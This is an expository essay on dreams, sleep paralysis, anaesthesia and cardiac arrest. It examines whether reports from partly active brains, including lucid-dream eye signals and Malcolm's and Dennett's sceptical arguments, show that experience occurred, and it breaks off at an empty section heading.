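# Dreaming, sleep paralysis and whether reports from partly active brains are evidence about consciousness

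## What are dreams, sleep paralysis and the other states in question?

On the ordinary view, a dream is a series of experiences during sleep. Sleep paralysis is a brief period at the edge of sleep in which a person feels awake but cannot move or speak, often while seeing, hearing or feeling things that are not there. People also describe experiences from general anaesthesia and from cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping blood. In each case the brain works differently than it does in waking life, and the person can say almost nothing until the state ends, so researchers rely mostly on what people say afterwards. Sleep scientists, anaesthetists, resuscitation doctors and philosophers disagree about how much these reports prove.

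*Isolated sleep paralysis* (Sawant, Parkar and Tambe, 2005) describes a 35-year-old man who came to an addiction clinic for help with drinking and complained of panic during sleep. When the psychiatrists asked for details, he told them about an unknown woman who stood by his bed and threatened to kill him. He felt her throttle him or hold down his limbs, and he could neither move nor shout. Each episode lasted two to five minutes. The episodes had begun eight years earlier at two or three a year, and by the time he sought help they came about twice a week. He had started drinking again to help him sleep, and he and his family had tried several faith healers.

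The psychiatrists diagnosed sleep paralysis, though their only evidence of the episodes themselves was his account. An EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, showed nothing abnormal between episodes. He continued to have episodes on the ward, but the team could not do the overnight recording that would have supported the diagnosis. He said the episodes happened while he was asleep, whereas the psychiatrists defined sleep paralysis as occurring in the transition between sleep and waking.

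### The stages of sleep

An overnight recording combines three measurements, which Keenan and Hirshkowitz (2011), in *Monitoring and Staging Human Sleep*, set out in detail. The EEG shows the brain's rhythms. Electrodes beside the eyes register eye movements, because the front of the eye carries a positive charge. A pair of electrodes under the chin gives a rough estimate of muscle tone. A scorer then goes through the night in blocks of 30 seconds and gives each block one of five labels:

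- Waking (W). In a relaxed person with closed eyes, a rhythm of 8 to 13 waves a second, strongest at the back of the head, fills more than half the block.
- N1, the lightest sleep. That rhythm gives way to low waves of mixed frequency, and the eyes may roll slowly.
- N2. Short bursts of faster waves (sleep spindles) and single large waves (K-complexes) appear against the same low background.
- N3, or deep sleep. Large waves, at two a second or slower, take up at least a fifth of the block.
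- R, or REM sleep. The EEG is low and mixed, the eyes make rapid movements, and chin muscle tone falls to its lowest level of the night.

N1, N2 and N3 together make up NREM sleep. The EEG in REM sleep strongly resembles that of waking, so identifying REM sleep depends largely on eye movements and chin muscle tone. The loss of muscle tone in REM sleep, called atonia, effectively paralyses the sleeper. After the French physiologist Michel Jouvet observed it in cats, researchers soon concluded that it keeps sleepers from acting out their dreams.

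People report dreams in 81.9% of awakenings from REM sleep and 43% of awakenings from non-REM sleep, according to a review cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015). People report dreams from non-REM sleep too often for "REM sleep" to be a synonym for "dreaming", and many researchers now hold that dreams can occur in every stage of sleep.

The labels are also less exact than they look. *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* had more than 2,500 scorers judge the same 1,800 blocks. They matched the majority's choice 82.6% of the time overall, but only 67.4% for N3 and 63.0% for N1. The scoring rules also smooth the record. A block without eye movements still counts as REM sleep if it directly follows clear REM sleep and the EEG and muscle tone have not changed. The rules make sense for an ordinary night, but they give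 every half-minute a single label, even when a person's muscles are in one state and much of the brain is in another.

### Consciousness, connectedness and responsiveness

Sleep stages describe the body and the brain's rhythms but leave open what, if anything, the sleeper experiences. To describe that, Luppi, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness*, adopt a scheme from earlier work on anaesthesia, distinguishing three things that occur together in waking life. Consciousness is the presence of any subjective experience, including a dream. Connectedness is experience of the surroundings, so events in the room affect what the person experiences. Responsiveness is an observable reaction to a stimulus or command that goes beyond reflex.

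Someone reading a book is conscious, connected to their surroundings and responsive, while someone in a coma may be none of these. This is why doctors have long taken a lack of response for a lack of consciousness, but the inference is unreliable. A dreamer has experiences without being connected to their surroundings, a state called disconnected consciousness. A surgical patient who is awake under a muscle relaxant has connected consciousness but cannot show it. Connectedness is itself a kind of experience, so it cannot occur without consciousness, but any other combination is at least conceivable.

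| State | Consciousness | Connectedness | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dreaming | Yes (disputed by a few philosophers) | Mostly no | No, apart from eye signals by some lucid dreamers |
| Dreamless sleep | Disputed | No | No |
| Sleep paralysis | Yes | Yes, but disputed in extent | Eye movements only |
| Sleepwalking | Disputed | Disputed | Partly |
| Surgical anaesthesia | Disputed | Usually no; disputed how often it persists | No, unless one arm escapes the muscle relaxant |
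| Ketamine, anaesthetic dose | Usually yes, by later report | Mostly no | No |
| Cardiac arrest | Disputed | Disputed | No, as a rule |

Supposedly dreamless sleep may still involve experience, because dreamless sleep is hard to identify. Researchers generally call sleep dreamless if the sleeper reported nothing on waking or if it was deep NREM sleep. Yet Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022), in *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?*, found that 20% to 70% of awakenings from deep NREM sleep yield a dream report, depending on the study. For general anaesthesia the range is 11% to 74%. Part of the variation probably comes from differences in how long researchers waited before asking and how they worded the question.

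Luppi and colleagues class sleep paralysis as conscious, connected and unresponsive, though "connected" needs some qualification. According to *Sleep Paralysis and Lucid Dreaming*, people in this state feel fully awake and aware of their surroundings, but their eyes are usually closed. If they seem to see the bedroom through closed eyelids, the brain must be producing the image, however accurate it is, so at least some of their apparent contact with the room is not perception. Others open their eyes and may see the real room with a hallucinated figure in it. By one estimate, 75% of episodes include hallucinations.

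Sleepwalkers, by contrast, act while seeming mentally absent. They may hold a conversation, handle objects or leave the house, and a few have killed. Descriptions of dream-like experience during sleepwalking go back to the eighteenth century. *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams* recounts how researchers largely dismissed them in the 1960s, when the first recordings showed that episodes began in deep NREM sleep, a stage they believed to be almost without dreams. That belief has since weakened, so the old descriptions are worth reconsidering. In *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes*, patients woken after episodes of sleep-talking reported an experience in 56% of cases.

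Ketamine, an anaesthetic that works differently from most others, gives the clearest drug-induced case of disconnected consciousness. Chauhan and Khan (2026), in *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, cite a study in which every participant emerging from ketamine described long, vivid dreams unrelated to the surroundings, while none did after propofol or xenon. They add that this does not show that every unresponsive patient on ketamine has experiences. Some survivors of cardiac arrest also describe vivid experiences, and a few describe the resuscitation itself, but it is disputed whether any of these experiences occurred while the heart was stopped.

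### What "partial brain activity" covers

Most of the states in the table involve partial brain activity, in which some brain systems or regions work as they do when a person is awake while others are asleep, suppressed by drugs or short of blood. Partial activity covers four rather different conditions.

In sleep paralysis, the muscle atonia of REM sleep continues in someone who feels awake. Raggi, Cosentino and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioural and Neurophysiologic Features of State Dissociation*, point out that waking, REM sleep and NREM sleep can overlap. MedLink's *Sleep paralysis episode (polysomnography)* describes a recorded episode in which the EEG had the mixed rhythms of REM sleep, the patient made occasional rapid eye movements, and the chin and leg muscles stayed completely silent until the patient could move again.

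Some regions of the brain can also stay asleep while others wake. According to *Sleep and Epilepsy Link by Plasticity*, in a sleep terror the systems that drive movement and alarm wake abruptly from NREM sleep while an area involved in thinking stays asleep. The sleeper is fully alarmed but cannot understand that there is no danger, or remember the agitation later. Sleepwalking is also a partial awakening.

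Anaesthetic drugs can produce a state in which the brain is only partly active. According to *General Anesthesia*, they do not shut down the whole brain and do not always abolish consciousness, contrary to an older view that they simply switch the brain off. Not all of them quieten the brain. Ketamine leaves the cortex, the brain's outer layer, active but disrupts the way its parts work together. Calling a state "partial" therefore does not indicate how dim or rich an experience might be.

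Loss of blood flow differs from the other states because it is an ongoing injury. Once the heart stops, the brain begins to run out of oxygen, and chest compressions restore only some of the flow. Brain activity may fade, persist for a time or return at different points during resuscitation. Sleep paralysis and sleepwalking rearrange processes that a healthy brain goes through every night, so findings about them do not carry over to cardiac arrest without further argument.

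### Why the evidence comes late

With narrow exceptions, people in these states cannot describe them at the time. Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, have signalled from REM sleep with an agreed pattern of eye movements, and some anaesthetised patients squeeze a hand on command when doctors keep the muscle relaxant out of one arm. These signals can mark a moment and answer a simple question. For anything fuller, researchers depend on a retrospective report, a description given after the state has ended, when the brain is in a different condition.

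Nilsen and colleagues describe how reports given after waking can mislead. Propofol and many other anaesthetics impair memory, so an experience may have happened and left no trace. People also tend to confabulate just after waking from sleep or anaesthesia, sincerely filling gaps in memory with invented content. An asymmetry underlies both problems, in that a person can notice having an experience but cannot notice having none. A report of dreaming about a train is therefore evidence of a dream, while a report of nothing could come from someone who experienced nothing or from someone who forgot.

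Delay makes reports of these states less reliable. Sawant and Kamble (2024), in *Overcoming Recurrent Isolated Sleep Paralysis*, describe a woman who, in April 2017, was unable to move as she saw a small girl playing near her bed and then felt a man lying beside her and choking her. She described this to a doctor in 2019. Nobody had witnessed any of her episodes, and the diagnosis was based on her history alone.

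Laboratories can greatly shorten the time between an experience and the report of it. Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, had a computer wake seven volunteers every 15 to 30 minutes over 44 nights and asked each time about the last thing they had experienced before the alarm. For *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers gave healthy men propofol or another sedative, dexmedetomidine, until they stopped responding, then woke them and interviewed them at once. Most reported some kind of internal experience. These conditions are much better than an interview in a clinic two years later, but according to *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep*, the drug state in such experiments corresponds to moderate sedation, not surgical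 anaesthesia. No comparable experiment is possible with cardiac arrest.

### Three questions about a report

An account from any of these states raises three questions, and each needs its own evidence:

- Did an experience occur, and did it occur during the state in question?
- What was it like?
- Was what it seemed to show true of the world?

Researchers can establish that someone had an experience without learning what it was like. Siclari and colleagues gave their volunteers a separate answer for this, "I was experiencing something but do not remember what", which sleep researchers now call a white report. Even an accurate description of an experience can mislead about the state it came from. *Focal epileptic seizures mimicking sleep paralysis* (2009) describes a woman whose episodes met the diagnostic criteria for sleep paralysis, but video and EEG recordings showed that they were epileptic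 seizures. Nothing in the case suggests that she described her experiences wrongly. The only clue to the seizures in her account was that her hallucinations were simple and always the same.

Whether the experience matched reality is a separate question, and the person having it sometimes gets the answer right at the time. In an earlier episode, the woman who later saw the girl by her bed heard a colleague's voice and bangles coming closer, and realised that this was impossible because the colleague was away. Others explain much the same experience differently. *Awake or Sleeping?* lists explanations that include a vengeful spirit in Japan, a ghost in Thailand and abduction by aliens in the United States. People who hold these beliefs and doctors who reject them can agree that the sleeper felt a presence and could not move. Doctors who dismiss the terror because the room was empty and believers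 who infer an intruder from the terror both fail to separate what the sleeper felt from what was in the room.

The accuracy of a report can help show when the experience happened. If a survivor of cardiac arrest correctly describes something that took place in the room while their heart was stopped, and could not have learned or guessed it by other means, that detail helps to date the experience. A hallucinated detail, such as a woman at the bedside who was never there, can't be used this way because it matches no real event.

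## Are dreams experienced during sleep, or made up on waking?

Dream reports seldom mention a real event that could show when the dream happened, yet almost everyone assumes that it happened during sleep. Rosen (2013), in *What I make up when I wake up*, calls this the received view and splits it into two claims: people have dream experiences while asleep, and they report them with reasonable accuracy after waking. The philosophers Norman Malcolm and Daniel Dennett disputed the first claim. Rosen defends it but disputes the second.

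Sceptics often cite a dream that included an event whose timing is known. In 1861 the French scholar Alfred Maury described a long, complex dream about the French Revolution that ended with his execution at the guillotine. He woke at that moment to find that the headboard of his bed had fallen on his neck. The blow presumably caused him to dream of the blade. But if he experienced the events in the order he remembered them, the dream was leading up to the execution before the headboard fell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maury suggested that such a dream enters memory all at once, at the moment of waking.

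### Malcolm's argument from the meaning of "asleep"

Malcolm, an American philosopher, set out his view in an article of 1956 and in the book *Dreaming* (1959). He accepted that people sincerely tell dreams, but he thought it made no sense to say that they had experienced anything while sound asleep. Rosen and Windt (2013), in *Reporting dream experience*, both reconstruct the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

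1. A word has a meaning only if speakers share criteria for applying it. Malcolm took this idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A purely private feeling cannot supply such a criterion.
2. A person is sound asleep if they are lying down, unaware of their surroundings and unresponsive. Anyone who answers the question "Are you asleep?" is awake, whatever the answer.
3. Nobody can judge "I am asleep" while asleep. To make the judgement, a person would first have to learn which state the phrase applies to, and nobody can learn that in sound sleep.
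4. Thinking, fearing and seeming to see things are states of consciousness, and a person in any state of consciousness is not sound asleep.
5. The story told on waking is therefore the only criterion for saying that someone dreamt.

Malcolm contrasted dream reports with reports of waking pain. Someone who says "I was in pain" may have winced at the time, and other people could have seen it. Malcolm argued that a sleeper's cry cannot support a dream report in this way, because it shows that the person was partly awake. A man who climbs a mountain in a dream does not climb one in his sleep, and Malcolm also saw no more reason to conclude that a man who is afraid in a dream feels fear in his sleep.

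Malcolm meant his argument to apply to the new sleep laboratories. In 1953 Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman had reported that 20 of 27 awakenings during rapid eye movements produced reports of detailed dreams, and Kleitman and William Dement went on to treat those eye movements as an objective sign of dreaming. Malcolm replied that they had replaced the only real criterion for dreaming, what people say when they wake, with a physiological one, and so were no longer studying dreams.

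Most critics rejected step 1. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor argued that people justify claims about hidden things by how simple, plausible and predictive a whole system of explanation is, without needing a criterion that settles each case with certainty. Step 2 fits everyday speech better than sleep science, which relies more on overnight recordings than on behaviour. Judged by those recordings, a person can shout or throw punches while asleep.

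Thomas Nagel had a simpler reply, which is hard to answer. Even if Malcolm is right that English speakers cannot correctly call anything in sleep an "experience", that is a fact about the word, and it leaves open whether being in that state is like anything for the sleeper. Malcolm was right, though, that researchers came to treat REM sleep as a sign of dreaming only because people woken from it reported dreams. The presence of REM sleep therefore cannot independently confirm those reports.

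### Dennett's insertion hypothesis

In "Are Dreams Experiences?" (1976), Dennett found Malcolm's position too drastic and treated the question as one for science. He imagined future researchers who knew enough about the sleeping brain to predict dream stories from eye movements and other measurements. He argued that, on the received view, they would need three processes to explain those stories: composing the dream, presenting it to the sleeper as an experience, and loading it into memory.

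Dennett then described an alternative in which the dream is never consciously presented. The brain unconsciously composes a story during REM sleep and loads it into memory, and the person wakes up remembering events they never experienced. In that case "it is not like anything to dream", although it is like something to remember a dream.

Dennett compared the stored stories to cassettes. In one version, the brain keeps a library of undreamt stories with various endings, and a noise or a touch on waking selects one that fits. With Maury's headboard, that would have been the story that ended at the guillotine. Rosen repeats another of Dennett's examples, from an experiment in which researchers dripped water on a man's back during REM sleep. On waking, he said he had been singing in an opera when water fell on the soprano. He had run to her, bent down and felt water dripping on his own back.

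Dennett chose his hypothesis because it was so counter-intuitive, without claiming it was true. He argued that if memory cannot rule out even this, it is no evidence on whether dreams are experienced, because an inserted memory and a genuine one would seem the same to the person waking up. He said he would be persuaded that dreams are experiences if the body were largely paralysed or inactive while most of the brain systems that govern waking activity were running. REM sleep, with its atonia and active cortex, comes close, though Windt notes that parts of the frontal and parietal lobes are comparatively quiet.

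Maury's dream fits the insertion hypothesis, but it also fits other explanations. He may already have been dreaming about the Revolution when the headboard fell. A dream on that subject could have gone in many directions, and the blow may have sent it towards the guillotine. Dennett rejected this kind of explanation because he thought the published cases did not suit a flexible plot, and he rejected coincidence because he thought such dreams were too common. Yet he admitted that most of the cases were anecdotes. Rosen proposes that the blow came first and the waking mind then supplied the build-up, or rearranged scenes to make one. These accounts differ on the order of events, and the only evidence for that order is Maury's memory. To test them, researchers need something in a dream that they can time without relying on the dreamer's memory.

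### The length of dreams and the movements of sleepers

If, as Maury suggested, a dream appears in memory all at once on waking, its length should not depend on how long the person was in REM sleep beforehand. Dement and Kleitman compared the two in 1957. *Is REM Density a Measure of Arousal during Sleep?* reviews their early work and reports that people's estimates of how long a dream had lasted correlated with the length of the REM period, which Maury's suggestion would not predict.

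The result is much weaker evidence against Dennett's view, which allows for the brain to compose the story unconsciously during REM sleep. Twenty minutes of composing might well produce a longer story than five.

The early researchers also checked whether eye movements matched dream content. A dream about throwing a basketball into a hoop, for example, should come with vertical eye movements. Rosen points out that these studies used small samples and that later experiments did not reproduce the results. She takes this as a sign that ordinary dream reports are often inaccurate, but a sleeper's eyes may not follow the dream scene closely, so even an accurate report might not match them.

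In REM sleep behaviour disorder, the muscle paralysis that normally accompanies REM sleep fails, and patients run, shout or fight while asleep. When they wake, they often report a dream containing the same action. One man who threw punches in his sleep said he had been dreaming of fighting a squirrel in the attic. Another, who killed his girlfriend, said he had been dreaming of fending off an intruder.

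These cases make it very unlikely that the whole dream is made up on waking, because the behaviour happened before the person woke. They are weaker evidence about the dream's details, since nobody could have guessed from the punches that the dream involved a squirrel. Rosen adds that the reported dream may come from a different part of the night than the observed behaviour, and a man who wakes mid-punch might also invent an opponent to explain the punch.

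Sleep talking gives more detail but matches waking reports less well. Arthur Arkin and colleagues used hypnosis to make a habitual sleep talker speak more. In one episode he mentioned a gallery that showed films of past experiences for a small charge, and on waking he described a theatre that ran films of your life. In another he mentioned what sounded like a hat from India made by a camel driver, but when woken directly from REM sleep he remembered only something about an old sheep herder's hat. Even where the words agree, a follower of Dennett could still argue that an unconscious process produced both the speech and the later memory.

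### Signals from inside a dream

A signal agreed in advance is harder to explain as something made up on waking. According to *Awake or Sleeping?*, the method rested on two earlier findings, that eye muscles escape the atonia of REM sleep and that a shift of gaze within a dream can move the sleeper's real eyes. In the late 1970s, Keith Hearne in England and Stephen LaBerge in the United States independently asked experienced lucid dreamers to look left and right in a fixed pattern as soon as they realised they were dreaming. The pattern appeared on the recording during sleep, and on waking the dreamers confirmed that they had been lucid and had made the signal.

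This bears directly on Malcolm's third step. Rosen argues that a person who makes the agreed eye movements on realising that they are dreaming has communicated "I am dreaming" from within sleep, whether or not we call it an assertion. The signal also marks a time in the recording, so researchers can examine what happened next. *The new science of sleep* describes an experiment in which lucid dreamers inside a brain scanner signalled that they were about to clench first one hand and then the other. The dreamt clenching activated the sensorimotor cortex, which is also active when a waking person moves a hand. Other dreamers have signalled at the beginning and end of an action, which shows that dreamt actions take time, sometimes slightly longer than the same actions when awake.

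A sceptic can reply, as Dennett suggested, that lucidity might be a literary device in the inserted story, a dream within a dream. Windt grants that the sceptic could also treat the eye movements as a by-product of the same unconscious composition. Rosen finds this implausible because, if the signals were an automatic, rehearsed habit, they should appear in any period of REM sleep, but they occur with reports of lucid dreams.

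The other reply is that the dreamers were not properly asleep. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)* argues that signalling almost always goes with arousal and that a signalled lucid dream may be better described as a conscious way of leaving sleep. An earlier EEG study by Ursula Voss and colleagues also placed lucid dreaming in a hybrid state between REM sleep and waking. The objection has some force, because the scoring rules give each half-minute one label, which could hide a mixture of sleep and waking. But it helps Dennett only a little, because even if lucid dreaming is a hybrid state, the dreamer still had the experience before waking up, at the time marked by the signal.

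### Questions answered during REM sleep

Dreamers using a fixed signal can communicate only what they agreed on before going to bed. In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (2021), Konkoly, Appel and colleagues asked questions whose answers the dreamers could not have prepared. Four laboratories, in the United States, Germany, France and the Netherlands, tested 36 people in 57 sessions. Some were practised lucid dreamers and others had little experience. One had narcolepsy, a sleep disorder in which people enter REM sleep very quickly and often have lucid dreams.

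The teams used different methods to ask questions and receive answers. During a nap, a 19-year-old American heard a voice ask for 8 minus 6, and within three seconds he answered by moving his eyes left and right twice. He gave the same answer when the researchers repeated the problem. The German team taught volunteers to understand sums in Morse code, sent as flashing lights or tones. The French participant with narcolepsy answered yes or no by contracting the muscles used for smiling or frowning.

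Participants signalled lucidity in 26% of the sessions. In 47% of those lucid episodes the researchers obtained at least one correct answer. They put 158 questions to people who had signalled, and for comparison they made 379 attempts during REM sleep in which the person neither signalled lucidity nor reported it later:

| Response | 158 questions in signalled lucid dreams | 379 attempts in non-lucid REM sleep |
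|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18.4% | 1 attempt |
| Wrong | 3.2% | 1 attempt |
| Ambiguous | 17.7% | 11 attempts |
| None | 60.1% | 366 attempts |

The 29 correct answers came from only six people, but they are still convincing because there were just five wrong ones. The sums had at least four possible answers, so someone guessing would have been wrong about three times for every correct answer. Raters who did not know how many eye movements to expect helped to count them. Three sleep scorers, who did not know when the questions were asked, judged whether the person was in REM sleep. The team counted a question only if at least two scorers judged that the person was, and all three did for 127 of the 158.

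The missing answers are harder to interpret. A dreamer may not have heard the question, or may have heard it as something else, lost track of it, or started to wake.

The team also woke participants and asked what had happened, which gave them a rare chance to compare dream reports with a record of the same moments. Many people remembered the questions, sometimes as a voice from outside the dream and sometimes as part of it, such as words on a radio. Some did not remember the exchange, and others remembered it differently from the recording. One German participant was asked "4 minus 0" and correctly signalled 4, but later said the question had been "4 plus 0".

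Another dreamer answered "5 minus 2" correctly without having signalled lucidity. The dreamer described being in bed in the sleep laboratory, solving a problem sent by a beeping lamp, and did not realise it was a dream. The real lamp did not beep. The dreamer thought the problem might have been "6 minus 3" and was sure only of the answer, 3.

In both cases the reported sum has the same answer as the real one, so the eye movements cannot show whether the dreamer misread the question during the dream or changed it afterwards. The second dreamer's account suggests a third possibility, that the answer stayed in memory and the mind rebuilt a question to fit it. Whichever is right, both dreamers did solve a sum and signal the answer during REM sleep, which is the central event in their reports. They got a detail wrong, and could not have discovered that without the recording.

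An earlier French experiment found disagreements in both directions, but also cases where the recording and the report agreed. In *REM sleep respiratory behaviours match mental content in narcoleptic lucid dreamers*, Oudiette, Dodet and colleagues (2018) asked 21 people with narcolepsy to dream of holding their breath or using their voice, and to mark the action with eye signals. In 16 naps, the recording showed a signal next to a matching change in breathing, and the person later described a matching dream. One woman held her breath for nine seconds and reported avoiding a poisonous smell in the subway.

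In five other naps, the recordings showed the signals and the pause in breathing, but the person remembered neither. After 14 naps, people said that they had been lucid and had signalled, but the researchers found no clear signal. Five of those 14 recordings showed unclear eye movements and suitable changes in breathing, and nine showed neither. The researchers let participants sleep on after the task, which may explain some of the forgetting but less easily explains the nine unsupported reports. Those patients may have been lucid in NREM sleep and unable to signal, dreamt of signalling without moving their eyes, or been mistaken.

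### Newer signals, and sleepers who are not lucid

Later studies have added other signals to eye movements. In *Lucid dreaming of a prior virtual-reality experience with ego-transcendent qualities*, participants sniffed twice when they started a task in the dream and four times when they finished it, so that researchers could time events within the dream. Greenwood (2026), in *The New Science of Dreaming*, describes Karen Konkoly's current method, in which sleepers respond to lights, sounds and vibrations by moving a cheek towards the side they came from. According to the BIAL Foundation's *Can we understand what is unfolding inside the dreaming mind* (2026), a team led by Konkoly and Delphine Oudiette has since shown that lucid dreamers can send reliable information in real time.

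The more important question is whether anything similar happens without lucidity. Türker, Munoz Musat and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli*, played real and invented words to 27 people with narcolepsy and 21 healthy volunteers during naps. They asked participants to smile three times for one kind of word and frown three times for the other, whether awake or asleep. One minute with words alternated with one minute of silence, which served as a baseline for chance muscle movements.

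In REM sleep without reported lucidity, people with narcolepsy responded to 34.2% of the words and made the same movements at 1.4% of matching points in the silent minutes. Their accuracy was typically about 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. In lucid REM sleep they responded to 52.7% of the words. Healthy volunteers, none of whom reported a lucid dream, responded to 6.5% of the words in REM sleep and made the same movements at 2.2% of matching points in silence. The difference between words and silence is unlikely to be chance, but the volunteers gave too few responses to measure their accuracy.

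These responses show that some sleepers can understand a word and act on an instruction without being lucid. They do not show that the sleeper was experiencing a dream, or even the word, because brains process a good deal unconsciously. Decisions in lucid dreams look more like deliberate choices. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How sleeping minds decide*, fitted a mathematical model of decision-making to performance on the word task. People with narcolepsy in lucid REM sleep classified 76.7% of real words and 66.9% of invented ones correctly. They gathered evidence less efficiently than when awake but waited for more of it before answering, and this added caution would not be expected of a reflex.

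Some of the "non-lucid" sleepers who smiled and frowned correctly may have been lucid at the time and forgotten it on waking. Türker and colleagues sorted the naps by what people said afterwards, and people reported remembering the task after 75.8% of lucid naps with a response but only 15.5% of non-lucid ones. Oudiette's patients had sometimes signalled that they were lucid and later denied it.

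### Do lucid dreamers tell us about ordinary dreams?

Lucid dreams are rare, and researchers mostly study people who are unusually good at having them. In *Inducing Lucid Dreaming Based on a Contemplative Practice of Compassion*, only one participant had a lucid dream during the night in the laboratory, and he was already a frequent lucid dreamer. Lucid dreamers also remember their waking instructions, reason better than ordinary dreamers and can control part of what happens, which may make their reports more accurate. A sceptic can accept every signal and still say that only lucid dreams are experiences, and that ordinary dreams are inserted into memory on waking, as Dennett suggested.

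The strongest reason to reject this division is that lucidity comes and goes within a single dream. Konkoly and colleagues note that a person may be lucid one moment, believe they are awake the next, and then perhaps become lucid again. Windt gives other examples in The Brains Blog's *Dream deception, cognitive corruption, and insight in dreams*. Some dreamers wonder whether they are dreaming and wrongly conclude that they are awake, perhaps because they can fly and take this as proof. Others know they are dreaming but are still afraid to jump off a cliff, or try to write the dream down so they will have the notes in the morning.

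If only lucid dreams were conscious, experience would have to start when dreamers realised they were dreaming and stop when they lost that insight. But dreamers describe realising something about a scene that was already around them. A sceptic can reply that the memory of the earlier scene was itself inserted, during sleep rather than on waking, but the hypothesis then needs a new insertion for each lapse.

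The dreamer with the beeping lamp provides useful direct evidence that dreams are experienced during sleep. This person answered correctly without knowing that it was a dream, and described the experience of answering. The evidence is limited because this is one case and the dream was about the experiment itself. REM sleep behaviour disorder provides many more cases without lucidity, but people with the disorder have a damaged mechanism for atonia and an unusual number of violent dreams.

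This evidence applies mostly to REM sleep, because nearly all the sleepers who signalled were in it. The dreams people report from NREM sleep are often shorter and more like thoughts. The signals are no reason to deny that people have these dreams, but they are little help in working out when the dreams happen.

### Windt's case for trusting reports

The philosopher Windt thinks it is a mistake to try to answer Dennett by collecting more evidence of this kind. Once researchers accept his condition that reports are not evidence, no result can rule out his hypothesis, because every new finding can be attributed to unconscious composition. Even the eye signals need a later report to confirm that the dreamer made them deliberately. Windt concludes that experiments can't settle the dispute directly and that researchers should ask which explanation of dream reports is best.

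Her argument is an inference to the best explanation. People wake up and describe vivid experiences. We would expect these descriptions if people had the experiences in sleep, and no rival hypothesis explains them as well. So people probably do have experiences in sleep, and reports given in good conditions probably reveal them.

The work is in showing that the rivals do worse. Windt offers several reasons:

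- The received view is simpler about memory. It lets the brain store dreams in the ordinary way, while the insertion hypothesis needs a special process for them. EEG research by Cristina Marzano and colleagues suggests that the brain encodes and recalls episodes by similar means in sleep and waking.
- Dreaming and memory can fail separately. Some patients stop dreaming without having amnesia, and people with amnesia can report images at sleep onset much like those of healthy people. This is puzzling if a dream is only a false memory formed on waking.
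- Dreams describe seeing, moving and being afraid, and the brain regions active in REM sleep include those for vision, movement and emotion.
- Anyone who accepts that lucid dreams and acted-out dreams are experiences needs a reason to exclude the rest.

The simplicity argument for the insertion hypothesis is weaker than it first appears. Dennett thought the hypothesis was simpler because it does without a conscious presentation, but it needs a special kind of memory instead. The finding that dreaming and memory can fail separately is better evidence, because it could have turned out otherwise.

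Windt limits her claim to reports collected in good conditions, which include prompt reporting and a well-worded question. In one study, people reported ten times as many dream emotions when asked to go through the dream line by line as when they told it freely.

Windt uses the same distinction against the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who noticed that from about 1930 to 1960 most people said they dreamt in black and white, and that opinion then shifted back to colour. Schwitzgebel infers that people do not know their own dreams well. Windt answers that the shift was in people's general opinions about dreaming. The one analysis of individual dream reports from the 1940s found colour about as often as later studies did, so the reports changed less than the opinions.

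She is right that this shows the method matters, but it does not show that prompt reports are accurate. Some of Konkoly's participants got the question wrong or forgot it, even though they gave their reports under nearly ideal conditions. Windt's argument is better support for the existence of dream experience than for any particular description of it.

### Rosen's case that reports are partly made up

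Rosen accepts that people have experiences in sleep, and regards eye signals as the best proof. But she argues that people often fabricate part of their dream reports when they wake, usually without meaning to. She prefers "fabrication" to "confabulation" because some dreamers leave out embarrassing scenes on purpose and many are openly unsure of what they remember.

She gives two main causes. Memory of dreams fades quickly, and people fill the gaps. The waking mind also tends to make dreams, which are often strange, more sensible. In one case a person woken from REM sleep described being chased without feeling any fear, but in the morning said they had been afraid in the same dream. Memory appears to have added the fear because being chased ought to be frightening.

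Rosen also cites Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which volunteers retelling a Native American story about ghosts left out many of the supernatural events or replaced them with more familiar ones. In a study of 56 people by Caroline Horton, those who rehearsed their dream reports kept repeating the first version, while those who did not recalled different elements at different times. Rehearsal seems to preserve the report, which may not match the dream.

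These findings are mostly about how a story changes after someone first tells it. The person who became afraid by morning had given a different report on waking, and it is reasonable to trust the earlier one. Bartlett's volunteers retold a story over months. Rosen argues that dreams fade so much faster that the same changes could happen within seconds, before the first report, but she has no direct evidence for this and says that nobody can yet measure how much fabrication occurs. She also cannot assume that a bizarre report is unaltered, since the dream may have been even more bizarre.

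In 2013 Rosen proposed having lucid dreamers describe their dreams as they happened, by moving their eyes in Morse code, and comparing this account with the one they gave on waking. The German team of 2021 tried something close to this, asking volunteers to answer sums in Morse code with their eyes. Five of the ten could not make the code clear enough even when awake, so they counted out the answer with left-right eye movements instead. These sums and the French breathing task still allowed the comparison on a small scale, and the results partly support Rosen's prediction. People forget exchanges, and sometimes they report one that differs from the recording. But in the French study, when the signals were clear and the dreamer remembered the task, the report and the recording agreed more often than not.

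### Which sceptical claim survives

Malcolm's argument that dreams are not experienced during sleep fails because a rule about the word "asleep" cannot settle what sleepers experience. Dennett's proposal that dreams are memories inserted on waking fails for lucid dreams, unless an unconscious process can hear a new sum, work it out, signal the answer and then insert a memory of having done so on purpose. Nobody has strictly refuted the proposal for ordinary dreams, and if Windt is right nobody can, but it is a poor explanation that gets worse with each exception it has to make.

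A person who wakes with a dream was very probably experiencing something beforehand, but the recordings support a narrower doubt, that much of the order of events, the links between them and the feelings attached to them may be added in the few seconds after waking. This is enough to explain Maury's dream without premonition or a stock of ready-made dreams stored in memory. He may have been dreaming of the Revolution when the headboard fell, or he may have felt the blow and woken with a few images that his mind arranged into a story ending at the guillotine. We cannot tell which from his report, and he would have been equally sure of it in both cases.

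## What does a report prove, and what does the lack of one prove?

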